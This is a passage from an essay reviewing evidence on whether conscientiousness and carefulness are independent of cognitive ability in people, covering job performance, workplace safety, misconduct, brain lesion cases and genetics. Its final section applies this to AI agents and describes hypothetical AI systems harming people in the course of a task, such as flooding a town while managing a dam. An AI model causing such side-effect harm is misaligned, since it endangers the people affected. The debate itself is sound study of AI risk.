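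At low conscientiousness, more able people lead less able people by .10 among the store managers and by practically zero in the other two groups, compared with .26 to .34 at high conscientiousness. If these equations are right, high ability does not make up for low conscientiousness.

The equations may not be right. The interaction terms explained only 1.6% of the variance in performance among the consumer goods managers and about half a percent in the other two groups. Harris-Watson and colleagues prefer another measure, by which ability accounts for 30% to 66% of the variation in the link between conscientiousness and performance, but that variation is itself small. They also used one-tailed tests, which count evidence in only one direction and halve the p-value. With two-tailed tests, the result for the consumer goods managers would not be significant.

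Whether the curve exists at all is disputed. Nickel, Roberts and Chernyshenko (2019) found no evidence of one in work, health or relationships.

The failure to find the interaction among the manufacturing workers is weak evidence against it. Harris-Watson and colleagues ran simulations to see how often effects as large as those in the other three groups would show up in a group of 261. The effect among the consumer goods managers would show up 68% of the time, but the other two would show up only 22% and 24% of the time. The employer had also used both ability and conscientiousness to choose the manufacturing workers. The least conscientious person hired scored −1.22, compared with −2.58 for the least conscientious applicant, so the group included hardly any very careless people.

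In another simulation, Harris-Watson and colleagues tested whether the curved equation would help an employer. They drew 1,000 pools of 100 "applicants" from each group and hired the best 20 from each pool using either the curved equation or a simple additive one. Among the consumer goods managers, the curved equation led to better-performing hires in 52% of pools and the additive one in 7%, with the rest tied. When they hired only the best 10, the figures were 30% and 29%. The applicants were drawn from the same people whose data were used to fit the equations, which favors the curved equation because it is more flexible, so a fair test would use new employees.

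### Schools and different kinds of jobs

Studies of academic performance tend to favour the multiplicative model. Friedrich and Schütz counted eight studies of how ability and conscientiousness combine to predict performance. In five, ability was more strongly related to achievement among conscientious students, and in the other three the interaction was not significant. One of the five also found compensation for one facet of conscientiousness, achievement striving, among low performers.

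The largest of these studies, *Conscientiousness and cognitive ability as predictors of academic achievement* (Meyer, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024), pooled data on 18,637 German upper secondary students. The sample was large enough to detect effects that most workplace studies would miss, and the interaction between conscientiousness and ability was small. PsyPost's *General intelligence and a strong work ethic are the best predictors* reports that another study found no multiplicative interaction between the two in predicting college grades.

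Shaffer and Postlethwaite (2013) pooled studies from many occupations and found that conscientiousness predicted performance less well in jobs that demand more cognitive ability, and better in routine ones. This could be because high ability makes up for low conscientiousness, since people in demanding jobs are mostly able. It could also be because the work is different. Following procedures is most of a filing clerk's job, but a research chemist also needs good ideas. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare more and less able people doing the same job.

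Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that high ability may not make up for low conscientiousness in jobs that require great accuracy, such as surgery and air traffic control, because even very able people in those jobs benefit from following rules and attending to detail. They had no data on such jobs. There is some evidence that high ability makes up for low conscientiousness in safety behaviour at work, which is a different outcome from task performance.

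### What the models imply for a very able but careless worker

With the invented weights, the additive model predicts performance of .2, slightly above average, for someone two standard deviations above average in ability and two below average in conscientiousness. The multiplicative model predicts −.2 and the compensatory model .6.

All three models predict .6 for an equally able person of average conscientiousness. Raising this worker's conscientiousness to average would therefore improve performance by .4 in the additive model and .8 in the multiplicative model, but not at all in the compensatory model. Only in the compensatory model could an employer who hires very able people ignore their conscientiousness.

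The additive model has the most support for job performance. When researchers find small departures from it at low or average levels of conscientiousness, these more often fit the multiplicative model. On this evidence, high ability can offset low conscientiousness in someone's overall performance, but it doesn't make conscientiousness less useful to them. With the revised validities, it takes about two-thirds of a standard deviation more ability to offset being one standard deviation lower in conscientiousness. With the estimate for ability from studies since 2000, it takes nearly a full standard deviation.

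High ability can make up for low conscientiousness in an overall rating without preventing the harm that carelessness causes. An electrician who diagnoses faults twice as fast as anyone else may deserve a good rating despite sometimes forgetting to switch off the power, but that speed doesn't protect anyone who touches a live wire.

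## Whether conscientiousness measures carefulness

If conscientiousness questionnaires measure carefulness, people with low scores should behave less safely and have more accidents. They do, but the differences are modest, and some other traits predict unsafe behaviour better. People with higher cognitive ability also have fewer accidents. Carefulness is probably weakly related to ability, but there is much less evidence for this than there is about conscientiousness.

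### Unsafe behaviour and accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of safety at work, leaving out driving. It treated safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting hazards, separately from accidents and injuries. The difference matters because careful workers can still be injured by chance, and a roofer can work without a harness for years and never fall.

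The table shows some of their correlations, corrected for measurement error. "Safety climate" is how seriously people think their workplace takes safety.

| Measure | Safe behaviour | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .18 | −.26 |
| Risk taking | −.28 | .20 (not significant) |
| Belief that one controls events | .35 | −.26 |
| Safety climate, as individuals see it | .49 | −.14 |
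| Safety motivation | .57 | no estimate |
| Safety knowledge | .61 | −.11 (not significant) |

Conscientiousness correlates more strongly with accidents than with behaviour, which is odd if, as Christian and colleagues assume, personality affects accidents only by changing what people do. The correlation with accidents should then be the correlation with behaviour (.18) multiplied by the correlation between behaviour and accidents, so it couldn't exceed .18.

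Chance could explain this, since the figure for behaviour comes from 1,317 people and the one for accidents from only 852. The researchers' choice to count "cognitive failures", everyday lapses of attention and memory, as a sign of low conscientiousness may also have contributed. Many accidents begin with a lapse, so people who report many lapses will tend to report many accidents. But a lapse can come from tiredness or a poor memory, even in someone who tries hard to be careful.

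In every sample behind the two figures for conscientiousness, people described both their own personality and their own safety record. Those who like to think of themselves as responsible may have given flattering answers about both, which would inflate the correlation. But self-reports don't always have this effect. Safety climate correlated slightly more strongly with official accident records (−.20) than with people's own reports (−.13).

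*A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) also found that conscientious people behave more safely. But agreeableness, which covers kindness and cooperation, explained more of the differences in behaviour than conscientiousness did. This makes sense if carefulness is partly concern for other people, which conscientiousness questionnaires barely measure. The analysis also supported the idea that personality affects accidents through behaviour, which makes the −.26 look too strong.

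*Counterproductive Work Behavior in Russian Nanotechnology Organizations* quotes an earlier study in which conscientiousness did not predict accident rates, perhaps because accidents are by definition outside people's control. That explanation goes too far, since people can control many causes of accidents, but it is a good reason to trust the correlation with behaviour more than the one with accidents. The best estimate of the correlation between conscientiousness and safe conduct is therefore about .18, which may be too high because it depends on self-reports.

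Safety motivation, the willingness to put effort into behaving safely, is closer to carefulness than conscientiousness is. No study in the meta-analysis had measured both safety motivation and conscientiousness, so Christian and colleagues assumed a correlation of .20 between them, based on studies of related things such as commitment to goals. If that is about right, many conscientious people are not especially motivated to behave safely.

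### Intelligence and injuries

The evidence on ability and accidents comes from much larger studies, which used official records. Whitley, Batty and colleagues (2010), in *Intelligence in early adulthood and subsequent risk of unintentional injury*, followed 1,109,475 Swedish men for an average of 24 years after they took an intelligence test. Of these men, 17.9% went to hospital at least once with an accidental injury during the follow-up.

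After the researchers adjusted for confounding variables, the rate of injury was 15% higher for each standard deviation lower in IQ. The increase was 53% for poisoning, 36% for fire, 25% for road accidents and 17% for falls. They found no clear relation with drowning. The risk fell steadily as IQ rose across the whole range, so the result doesn't come only from men with very low scores.

With over a million men, even a weak relation is easy to detect. A 15% higher rate means about 20% of men one standard deviation below average would have an injury of this kind, compared with about 16% of men one standard deviation above. This is equivalent to a correlation of about −.06. The workplace studies found an uncorrected correlation of −.22 between conscientiousness and accidents, but that figure comes from a few hundred people's own reports of their accidents, so the two correlations aren't really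 comparable.

Carefulness does not explain all of the relation between IQ and injury. Whitley and colleagues also counted admissions for complications of medical care, which were 20% more frequent for each standard deviation lower in IQ. That is a larger increase than for falls, yet patients can rarely prevent such complications by being careful. Men with lower scores may have been in worse health or received worse treatment. Differences in health, work and housing could also account for part of the relation with other injuries.

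Social class is the most obvious alternative explanation. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) followed 65,765 people born in Scotland in 1936 from age 11 to 79. Each additional standard deviation of childhood intelligence was associated with a 19% lower rate of death from injury. In a representative part of the sample, the researchers adjusted for the father's occupation, overcrowding at home, absence from school, height and disability. This weakened the associations between intelligence and the various causes of death by only 10% to 26%.

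The adjustment may have been incomplete. Iveson, Čukić and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample*, point out that such indicators capture social class imperfectly. They compared siblings to deal with this problem, but they studied deaths from all causes together. Adjusting for adult social class, on the other hand, can remove too much. If ability gets people into office jobs, where there are fewer physical hazards, then adjusting for occupation also removes part of ability's effect. But those people are safer because of where they work, and are not necessarily more careful.

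Few studies measure ability and personality in the same people and follow them long enough to count accidents. Falkstedt, Sorjonen and colleagues (2013), in *Psychosocial Functioning and Intelligence Both Partly Explain Socioeconomic Inequalities in Premature Death*, came close, with 42,192 Swedish men. When the men were about 18, the army tested their intelligence, and psychologists interviewed them for 20 to 30 minutes and rated their "psychosocial functioning". The rating covered willingness to take responsibility, persistence, initiative, emotional stability and outgoingness, so it measured conscientiousness mixed with other traits.

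Men with low intelligence scores died of injuries between the ages of 40 and 57 at 2.58 times the rate of men with high scores. Men with low ratings of psychosocial functioning died of injuries at 2.39 times the rate of men with high ratings. The two measures correlated at .30, and neither ratio was adjusted for the other measure, so each probably includes some of the other measure's effect. The injury deaths also included violent deaths. Still, the results suggest that ability and something like conscientiousness predict serious harm about equally well.

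### Misconduct at work

Misconduct is a different outcome from accidents because most of it, such as stealing from an employer, is deliberate. But an employee who ignores the harm their conduct does to others isn't being careful, and cognitive ability could plausibly help people foresee that harm.

Conscientiousness predicts misconduct fairly well. Michael Wilmot, who reviewed 92 meta-analyses of the trait, says it predicts an absence of counterproductive behaviour "really well" (University of Toronto, *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success*).

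The evidence on whether abler people misbehave less is mixed. *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability* (Harris, 2020) describes two reasons Dilchert and colleagues discussed in 2007 for expecting this: abler people may reason better about right and wrong, and they can better foresee the long-term consequences. Three large studies, including the one by Dilchert and colleagues, suggested a modest negative correlation between ability and misconduct. But when Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh pooled the research in 2014, they found no clear relation, while personality predicted misconduct much better.

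The pooled correlation between cognitive ability and misconduct was slightly negative when the data came from supervisors or records, and practically zero when people reported their own misconduct. Able employees may simply be better at not getting caught. However, neither correlation differed reliably from zero, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

Harris suggests that ability matters mainly by holding back people who are inclined to misbehave. To test this, Harris combined conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability into a broader trait called stability. In two studies, stability was most strongly related to misconduct among people of low ability. If that is right, an average correlation near zero could hide an effect of ability on people with low stability.

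If the average correlation is exactly zero, this explanation implies that ability increases misconduct among people with above-average stability. Suppose, with invented weights, that misconduct equals −.3S + .1SA, where S is stability and A is ability, both with a mean of 0. The effect of ability is then .1S, so ability reduces misconduct when stability is below average and increases it by the same amount when stability is equally far above average. Nothing in Harris's reasoning predicts that increase. A small negative correlation overall, which the pooled evidence can't rule out, would fit the explanation better.

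### Whether ability changes the link with safety

If able people can foresee danger without being conscientious, a conscientiousness questionnaire should predict their safety behaviour less well than it predicts that of less able people. Postlethwaite and colleagues (2009), in *The moderation of conscientiousness by cognitive ability when predicting workplace safety behavior*, tested this in 219 workers. The reported result is that low conscientiousness matters most for safety behaviour among less able workers.

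A sample of 219 is too small to establish how large the effect is. The interaction would have to account for about 3.5% of the variance in safety behaviour to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. In the studies of job performance by Harris-Watson and colleagues, the interactions accounted for 1.6% or less. Effects that reach significance in small samples have mostly been exaggerated by chance, so a larger study would probably find a weaker interaction, if it found one.

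The pattern could also appear without ability making up for anything. For example, less able, less conscientious workers might commit 40 unsafe acts a year, and high ability and high conscientiousness might each halve that number.

| | Low conscientiousness | High conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 40 | 20 |
| High ability | 20 | 10 |

If high conscientiousness halved unsafe acts, from 40 to 20 among less able workers and from 20 to 10 among more able ones, a standard test would show a compensatory interaction, even though the proportional reduction was the same. An employer who wants to prevent as many unsafe acts as possible should still care more about the reduction among less able workers, because it is larger. But able workers with low conscientiousness would still commit twice as many unsafe acts as able workers with high conscientiousness, so the result wouldn't mean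 that ability had replaced care.

### Cautiousness, dependability and order

A narrower trait, most obviously cautiousness, might measure carefulness better than conscientiousness as a whole. In the meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, risk taking, which is nearly the opposite of cautiousness, correlated with safe behaviour at −.28, a stronger correlation than the .18 for conscientiousness. Beus and colleagues found that impulsiveness and sensation seeking were also related to safety behaviour.

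But many ordinary mistakes probably have little to do with cautiousness. *Personality domains and traits*, a study of drivers, distinguished errors and lapses from deliberate violations. Risk taking and hostility best predicted ordinary violations. Irresponsibility, roughly the opposite of dependability, was among the best predictors of both errors and lapses. A driver who avoids risks may therefore keep to the speed limit but still forget to check the mirror.

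Dependability covers that side of carefulness better, though a dependable person can reliably do the wrong thing. Someone who has promised to finish a job by Friday may skip the final inspection to keep the promise.

Of the facets of conscientiousness, order has the weakest case for measuring carefulness. None of the results for narrower traits in these studies links tidiness itself to fewer accidents or safer behaviour, although a missing tool is easier to notice in a tidy workshop, and people with orderly habits may find checklists less of a burden.

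Some traits relevant to carefulness are not part of conscientiousness. *The influence of individual differences on organizational safety attitudes* (Henning, 2009) describes a study in which altruistic people and anxious people had better attitudes towards traffic safety. Beus and colleagues also found that altruism and anger were related to safety behaviour. So a person may be careful because they worry, or because they care about other people, without being especially self-disciplined.

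Among the facets of conscientiousness, a combination of cautiousness and dependability is probably the best stand-in for carefulness. Excluding the Project Talent data, Stanek and Ones found that cautiousness correlates with ability at .03 and dependability at .16. Rikoon and colleagues found an average correlation of .43 among the facets they measured. If cautiousness and dependability correlate with each other at that level, an equal mixture of the two would correlate with ability at about .11, compared with .01 for conscientiousness as a whole.

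### A surgeon and a pilot

A conscientiousness score can be a poor guide to how careful someone is. A surgeon who works eighty hours a week, keeps every appointment and reads the latest research could score high but still skip the instrument count before closing a wound. A low score could belong to a pilot who loses keys, answers letters months late and leaves dishes unwashed, but has never skipped a pre-flight check.

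Suppose the surgeon scores two standard deviations below average on cautiousness and one above average on each of Johnson's other five facets. These scores add up to 3. If the six facets correlate at .43 on average, the standard deviation of their sum is √(6 + 30 × .43), or about 4.3. The surgeon is therefore about 0.7 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, higher than roughly three-quarters of people.

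The pilot might score two standard deviations below average on orderliness, one below on both self-discipline and achievement-striving, one above on cautiousness, and average on the rest. The total of −3 is lower than roughly three-quarters of people's scores. An airline or hospital that hired by total score would prefer the person who skips checks.

Cautiousness scores alone rank these two correctly, but I chose the scores so that they would. A real surgeon who thinks for a long time before every incision, and who has never left an instrument inside a patient, might decide that the count is a waste of time and skip it. That surgeon's answers to the four cautiousness statements in Johnson's short inventory would not reveal this.

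Accident records could mislead too. A skilled surgeon who skips the surgical count may have fewer complications than a careful but clumsy colleague. A pilot's perfect record may owe a lot to the airline, since even a careless pilot will find it hard to skip a checklist item if a co-pilot reads each one out. In the meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, safety climate predicted safe behaviour much better than conscientiousness did, and a work group's shared view of its safety climate correlated with accidents at −.39.

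To find out how careful the surgeon and the pilot are, we would have to watch what they do when skipping a check is easy and they think nobody will notice.

### How independent carefulness is of ability

We can infer little about how carefulness relates to ability from the near-zero correlation between conscientiousness and ability. Suppose carefulness correlates with conscientiousness at q, and conscientiousness doesn't correlate with ability at all. Conscientiousness then accounts for q² of the variance in carefulness, and ability could account for any share of the rest, so the correlation between carefulness and ability could be anywhere between −√(1 − q²) and √(1 − q²).

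| Correlation between carefulness and conscientiousness (q) | Possible correlation between carefulness and ability |
|---|---|
| .20 | −.98 to .98 |
| .50 | −.87 to .87 |
| .80 | −.60 to .60 |
| .95 | −.31 to .31 |

Even if conscientiousness questionnaires measured carefulness far better than they seem to, carefulness could still be strongly related to ability. Arguing that carefulness and ability are independent therefore requires more direct evidence about carefulness.

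The hospital data provide a rough check. If ability prevented injuries only by making people more careful, the correlation between ability and injury would equal the correlation between ability and carefulness times the correlation between carefulness and injury. Ability correlates with injury at about −.06. If carefulness correlates with injury at −.22, as conscientiousness does with self-reported accidents, ability and carefulness would have to correlate at about .27.

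That figure is probably too high, because ability also protects people in other ways, such as by getting them safer jobs. But it could be too low if −.22 exaggerates how much carefulness prevents serious injuries. It may, because luck and other people's mistakes also put people in hospital. The near-zero results for misconduct suggest a weaker relation, as does the .11 for the mixture of cautiousness and dependability.

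A correlation of .1 to .25 therefore seems more likely than zero. People who reason well may find it easier to think of what could go wrong, and precautions make more sense to someone who understands the danger. Of every 1,000 people in the more able half of the population, about 535 would also be in the more careful half if the correlation were .11, and about 587 if it were .27. Even the higher figure leaves more than 400 in the less careful half.

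## Whether the two traits have separate causes

Conscientiousness and ability could be uncorrelated because they share no causes, or because they share causes whose effects cancel, as the effects of sleep and the speed-drilling school did in the invented example. Comparing people's scores can't show which explanation is right. Researchers learn more by studying things that change the traits or make people differ in them, such as brain damage, genes, age and training.

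The two traits appear to share some causes. Many of the same genetic variants probably affect both, and damage to one area at the front of the brain may impair both. But damage to a nearby area can leave a person unable to manage their life well without lowering their intelligence test scores, so responsible conduct depends on something those tests don't measure.

### What an injury can show

Suppose that after a brain injury a man stops paying his bills but still does well on intelligence tests. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation. It doesn't by itself show that the two capacities depend on different parts of the brain, because keeping up with bills for years might just demand more of the same capacity than the tests do. Similarly, someone with a mildly sprained ankle can walk but not run, even though both use the same legs.

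A double dissociation is harder to explain away. It requires a second patient, injured in a different part of the brain, who has the opposite problem. She does badly on the tests but still pays every bill on time. If paying bills were the more demanding task, she should have trouble with it too. Together, the two patients show that each capacity depends on something the other does not.

Even then, the capacities may have other causes in common. Two lamps can burn out separately, but a power cut puts out both.

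### Patient EVR

In 1985, Eslinger and Damasio described a man known as EVR, whose case Schneider and Koenigs (2017) retell in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. EVR had been prudent and responsible, at work and at home, until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

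He lost his job because he had become unreliable and disorganised. He went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture, his long marriage ended, and a new relationship with a disreputable partner soon failed. Eventually he had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on virtually every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function. (Executive functions, as *Opening the "Black Box"* defines them, are the skills people use to fit their actions to their goals in difficult or unfamiliar tasks, such as holding back a response or switching between rules.)

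A larger group of patients with the same kind of damage as EVR also made poor decisions and had trouble pursuing goals. But they were irritable and socially inappropriate too, their emotions were blunted, and they had little insight into any of these problems. The injury therefore changes much more than conscientiousness. Because patients lack insight, a questionnaire might also miss the change, since a patient could sincerely go on agreeing with the item "Carry out my plans".

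It is less clear whether such patients lose a disposition to take care or an ability that ordinary tests miss. When asked to search for an apartment, patients with ventromedial damage took longer than healthy people and still found fewer workable options. They seem to plan badly even when they are trying, which limits their maximum performance as well as their typical performance.

The best-known experiment with these patients, the Iowa Gambling Task, can be interpreted both ways. Players draw cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses them money. Two decks lose money in the long run, but keeping an exact tally is too hard, so players have to go by experience. Healthy people gradually come to avoid the bad decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand.

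Perhaps they no longer feel the unease that makes other people hesitate, in which case the injury has removed part of what makes a person careful. But Schneider and Koenigs also describe patients who struggle to adjust when a rewarding choice turns bad, or to imagine events far in the future. Those are failures of learning and foresight, which are most naturally counted as abilities. EVR's history shows that high test scores don't guarantee responsible conduct, but such conduct may still depend on abilities the tests don't measure.

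### The missing half of the double dissociation

EVR's case is only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be patients whose general ability has fallen but who are as reliable and cautious as before. A stroke that damages language can lower someone's verbal scores without making them reckless, but that is the loss of a particular skill rather than of general ability.

A study of 344 patients with brain damage comes closest to showing that the two traits have separate causes. According to Schneider and Koenigs, it found that poor performance on the gambling task was associated mainly with ventromedial damage. Poor executive function was associated with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies higher up and further to the side. This is a double dissociation between two kinds of task, but neither task measures conscientiousness.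 Several other studies have found that dorsolateral damage can also impair performance on the gambling task, apparently because it weakens executive function.

Dorsolateral damage may affect conscientiousness as well. *The virtue of temperance*, a review of the neurobiology of self-restraint, cites a study of people with traumatic brain injuries in which damage to the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was associated with low conscientiousness. So a patient whose executive function has declined may no longer pay every bill on time. But the same damage was also associated with high neuroticism, and more neurotic people may describe themselves more harshly.

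Brain scans link conscientiousness to the same region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. *Cortical morphometry of the five-factor model of personality* found that the region's structure was related to conscientiousness, but also to neuroticism and openness, and concluded that personality reflects many small effects throughout the brain. An overlap in this region is weak evidence of a shared cause, because the region is large and different circuits within it could serve different traits.

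If these findings hold up, injuries can damage conduct alone, or conduct and reasoning together, but there is no clear case of an injury that lowers general ability and spares conduct. The simplest explanation is that responsible conduct requires a certain amount of reasoning plus something else. That would also fit the near-zero correlation between the two traits among healthy adults, most of whom presumably reason well enough for responsible conduct.

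### Genes that affect both traits

Twin studies estimate a trait's heritability, which is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The simplest method doubles the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins. If conscientiousness correlated at .45 between identical twins and .22 between fraternal twins, its heritability would be 2 × .23, or 46%. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heritability of personality traits is typically about 30–60%, and that growing up in the same home usually makes people no more alike in personality.

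Two heritable traits can depend on different genes. Researchers check for shared genetic influences by calculating a genetic correlation, which measures whether the variants that raise one trait also tend to raise the other. This correlation can be near zero even when the traits share genes, if some variants raise both traits and others raise one but lower the other.

Suppose for simplicity that equally many variants affect each trait and that all the effects are the same size. If a share s of the variants affects both traits, and a share p of those pushes the two traits in the same direction, the genetic correlation is

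s(2p − 1).

The result is zero if no variants affect both traits (s = 0). It is also zero if every variant affects both, half of them in the same direction and half in opposite directions (s = 1, p = .5).

Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021) estimated the genetic correlation between conscientiousness and cognitive ability in *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*. (A GWAS, or genome-wide association study, tests a very large number of genetic variants, one by one, for a relation with a trait.) Genetic influences on cognitive performance correlated negatively with those on conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, at between −.25 and −.12. By comparison, genetic correlations between different cognitive abilities are typically above .50, according to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*.

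A genetic correlation of −.12 doesn't show how many variants the traits share. By the formula, it could mean that only 12% of variants affect both traits, all in opposite directions, or that every variant affects both, 44% in the same direction and 56% in opposite directions.

Hindley, Shadrin and colleagues (2023) looked for the overlap directly in *Multivariate genetic analysis of personality and cognitive traits reveals abundant pleiotropy*. Pleiotropy means that one variant affects several traits. They analysed 35 measures of neuroticism and cognitive function together, in up to 336,993 people, and found 431 genome regions related to them. Of these, 153 did not appear in separate analyses of neuroticism and cognitive function, which suggests that variants there affect both. Yet the average genetic correlation between the two sets of measures was only −.15.

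In 360 of the 431 regions, the leading variant had opposite effects on neuroticism and cognitive function, so the effects of the strongest variants did not cancel out. The case for widespread cancelling depends more on a statistical model of the many weaker variants.

Hindley and colleagues studied conscientiousness only in follow-up tests, using data on 59,225 other people. With help from the first set of results, they found 36 regions related to it. Across the Big Five, between 46% and 74% of the regions for each trait also appeared in the first set. These percentages overstate what conscientiousness and ability have in common. The first set included neuroticism, so a region could appear there because of neuroticism and have nothing to do with ability. The method also favours regions that already stood out in the first set, which makes a large overlap likely. But at least some of the overlap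 is real, since using it improved the prediction of conscientiousness 2.6-fold in a separate Norwegian sample.

### If genes and experience pull in different directions

A negative genetic correlation is puzzling when the traits themselves correlate at about zero. Experience might make up the difference. If we leave out the effects of a shared home, the correlation between two traits is

r = r_g√(h₁²h₂²) + r_e√((1 − h₁²)(1 − h₂²)),

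where h₁² and h₂² are the heritabilities, r_g is the genetic correlation and r_e is the correlation between the effects of everything else. Suppose that both heritabilities are 50%. A genetic correlation between −.12 and −.25 then contributes between −.06 and −.125 to r. For r to be .01, as Stanek and Ones found, r_e has to be between .14 and .27. Genes would push the traits slightly apart while experience pushed them together, perhaps because good teaching improves both.

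These figures may not belong in the same calculation, though. The genetic correlation covers only common variants, which account for about 10% of the differences in personality, according to Schwaba and colleagues. Twin studies attribute 30–60% of those differences to genes. The correlation could be different for rarer variants.

Any fault in the questionnaires also affects the genetic correlation. If able people rate themselves too harshly because they compare themselves with hard-working peers, genetic variants that raise ability will seem to lower conscientiousness, and more genetic data won't correct this. The negative genetic correlation is therefore not good evidence that genes for ability make people less conscientious, although it is evidence against a strong positive genetic link.

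### A zero that the method builds in

Demange and colleagues mainly wanted to find genetic influences on education other than those on cognitive ability. They combined a study of how long 1,131,881 people had stayed in education with a study of cognitive performance in 257,841. For each genetic variant, they took its effect on education and subtracted the part they would expect from its effect on cognitive performance. The remainder, which they call "noncognitive", accounts for 57% of the genetic variance in education.

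The subtraction makes the genetic correlation between the cognitive and noncognitive parts exactly zero, so the zero is not a finding about people. Demange and colleagues say this clearly, and they add that the two kinds of skill probably influence each other as people develop.

They also found that some genes affect both parts in the same direction and others in opposite directions. This looks like the cancelling described above, but the subtraction itself could produce some of it. With the weights in their model, about half (.2237/.4465) of a variant's effect on cognitive performance is subtracted from its effect on education. So if a variant raises cognitive performance by .02 and has no effect on education, the remainder is −.01, and the variant would appear to harm noncognitive skills even if it had no effect on motivation or self-control.

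The remainder is not a measure of conscientiousness either. Its genetic correlation with conscientiousness is only .13, compared with .30 for openness. It also still contains some cognitive ability. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* criticises the study for relying on a single short test, and points out that the remainder has a genetic correlation of .31 with other measures of intelligence. A later study, *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development*, added measures of memory, speed and executive function to the cognitive side. That should leave less ability in the remainder, but the method still sets the correlation between the two parts to zero.

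Demange and colleagues also reported genetic correlations for two traits that bear more directly on carefulness. Cognitive performance had a genetic correlation of −.35 with both risk tolerance and delay discounting, which is a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. On this evidence, genetic variants associated with higher ability tend to go with slightly lower conscientiousness but more caution and patience. That fits the earlier estimate that carefulness has a weak positive correlation with ability, though people who avoid risk may still forget routine safety checks.

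### Ageing

People on average become more conscientious in early adulthood, when their fluid ability is already starting to decline. Whatever makes them more conscientious at that age evidently doesn't preserve their ability to reason.

The fact that conscientiousness rises with age while reasoning declines is weaker evidence for separate causes than it seems. Vocabulary also keeps growing while reasoning declines, yet the large genetic correlations among cognitive abilities suggest that vocabulary and reasoning share some causes. Age also brings several changes at once. Between 20 and 35, a person's brain may slow down while they take on a mortgage, a child and a job, and these responsibilities may make them more conscientious.

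Averages can also hide a link between changes in the two traits. Suppose that between the ages of 20 and 40 everyone gains conscientiousness and loses fluid ability, but those who lose the least ability gain the most conscientiousness. Average conscientiousness rises and average ability falls, even though the changes are positively correlated across people. The studies of later life that Friedrich and Schütz cite show some sign of such a link, and if failing health explains it, health is a shared cause.

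### Attempts to change one trait

Experiments could settle more than the evidence above. If a randomised trial shows that a programme raises conscientiousness but not ability, something in the programme affects one trait but not the other.

The closest evidence comes from randomised trials of preschool programmes. Demange and colleagues cite several, including research on the Perry Preschool Program in the United States, in which the programmes improved education, employment and adult health but had no lasting effect on cognitive ability. Because the trials assigned children at random, the programmes themselves very likely caused the benefits, and they must have done so through something other than a lasting rise in cognitive ability.

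That something may not have been conscientiousness. The children might have become more motivated or better behaved, or they might have learned to read a little earlier and stayed ahead at school after the boost to their ability faded. Demange and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute what "noncognitive skills" are and how much they matter.

A better experiment would train adults in habits such as planning and checking, then measure both traits for several years. It couldn't rely on self-ratings, since people who have just been trained to be organised know which answers are expected. Ability scores would also be hard to interpret, because people who try harder on a test score higher. Training that made people more diligent could therefore raise their scores without improving their reasoning.

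### Separate causes and separable traits

Conscientiousness and cognitive ability almost certainly don't have entirely separate causes. The largest recent genome-wide study of personality combined 46 groups of participants, and its analysis of conscientiousness included more than half a million people. Schwaba and colleagues conclude from such work that many thousands of genetic variants may affect a personality trait, each by a minute amount. Some researchers expect nearly every variant to be related to personality, directly or indirectly. If cognitive ability depends on a similar number of variants, the two traits must share some.

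For anyone trying to make a person or an AI system more careful, it matters more whether anything can change one trait without changing the other. EVR's operation did roughly that, if we take his conduct as a sign of his conscientiousness and his test scores as a measure of his ability. The preschool trials provide much weaker evidence that how people live can improve without a lasting gain in ability.

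But it is easier to damage one trait without the other than to build it without the other. An operation was enough to undo EVR's prudent habits, and no known operation would restore them. He may have taken years to learn those habits, and he could well have relied on his intelligence to do so.

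## The argument from people to AI, premise by premise

The evidence about people suggests an argument about AI agents:

1. Across people, ability and conscientiousness are nearly uncorrelated.
2. If care were a by-product of competence, abler people would be more careful.
3. So in people, care is a separate disposition.
4. AI agents resemble people in the relevant respect.
5. So developers should treat carefulness in AI as separate from competence.

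The argument makes it plausible that a very capable AI agent could be careless, but it doesn't show that one will be. Whether an agent is careless depends mostly on how developers train it, and we can learn little about that from studies of people.

### Two views of carefulness

On the by-product view, carefulness comes with enough competence and needs no separate source. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends a similar view in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He discusses scenarios such as an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town because nobody mentioned the town. Pinker thinks these scenarios are self-refuting, because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argues that the ability to balance conflicting goals "is intelligence",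 not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes a similar position. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes him as saying that any program smart enough to subvert human society to achieve goals people had set would also understand the problems it was causing them.

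Russell replies that the machine may well be aware of the problems, but has no reason to avoid them if they concern things its goals leave out. This fits the separate-disposition view, on which carefulness can be high or low at any level of competence, so someone has to instil and measure it separately. Russell relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

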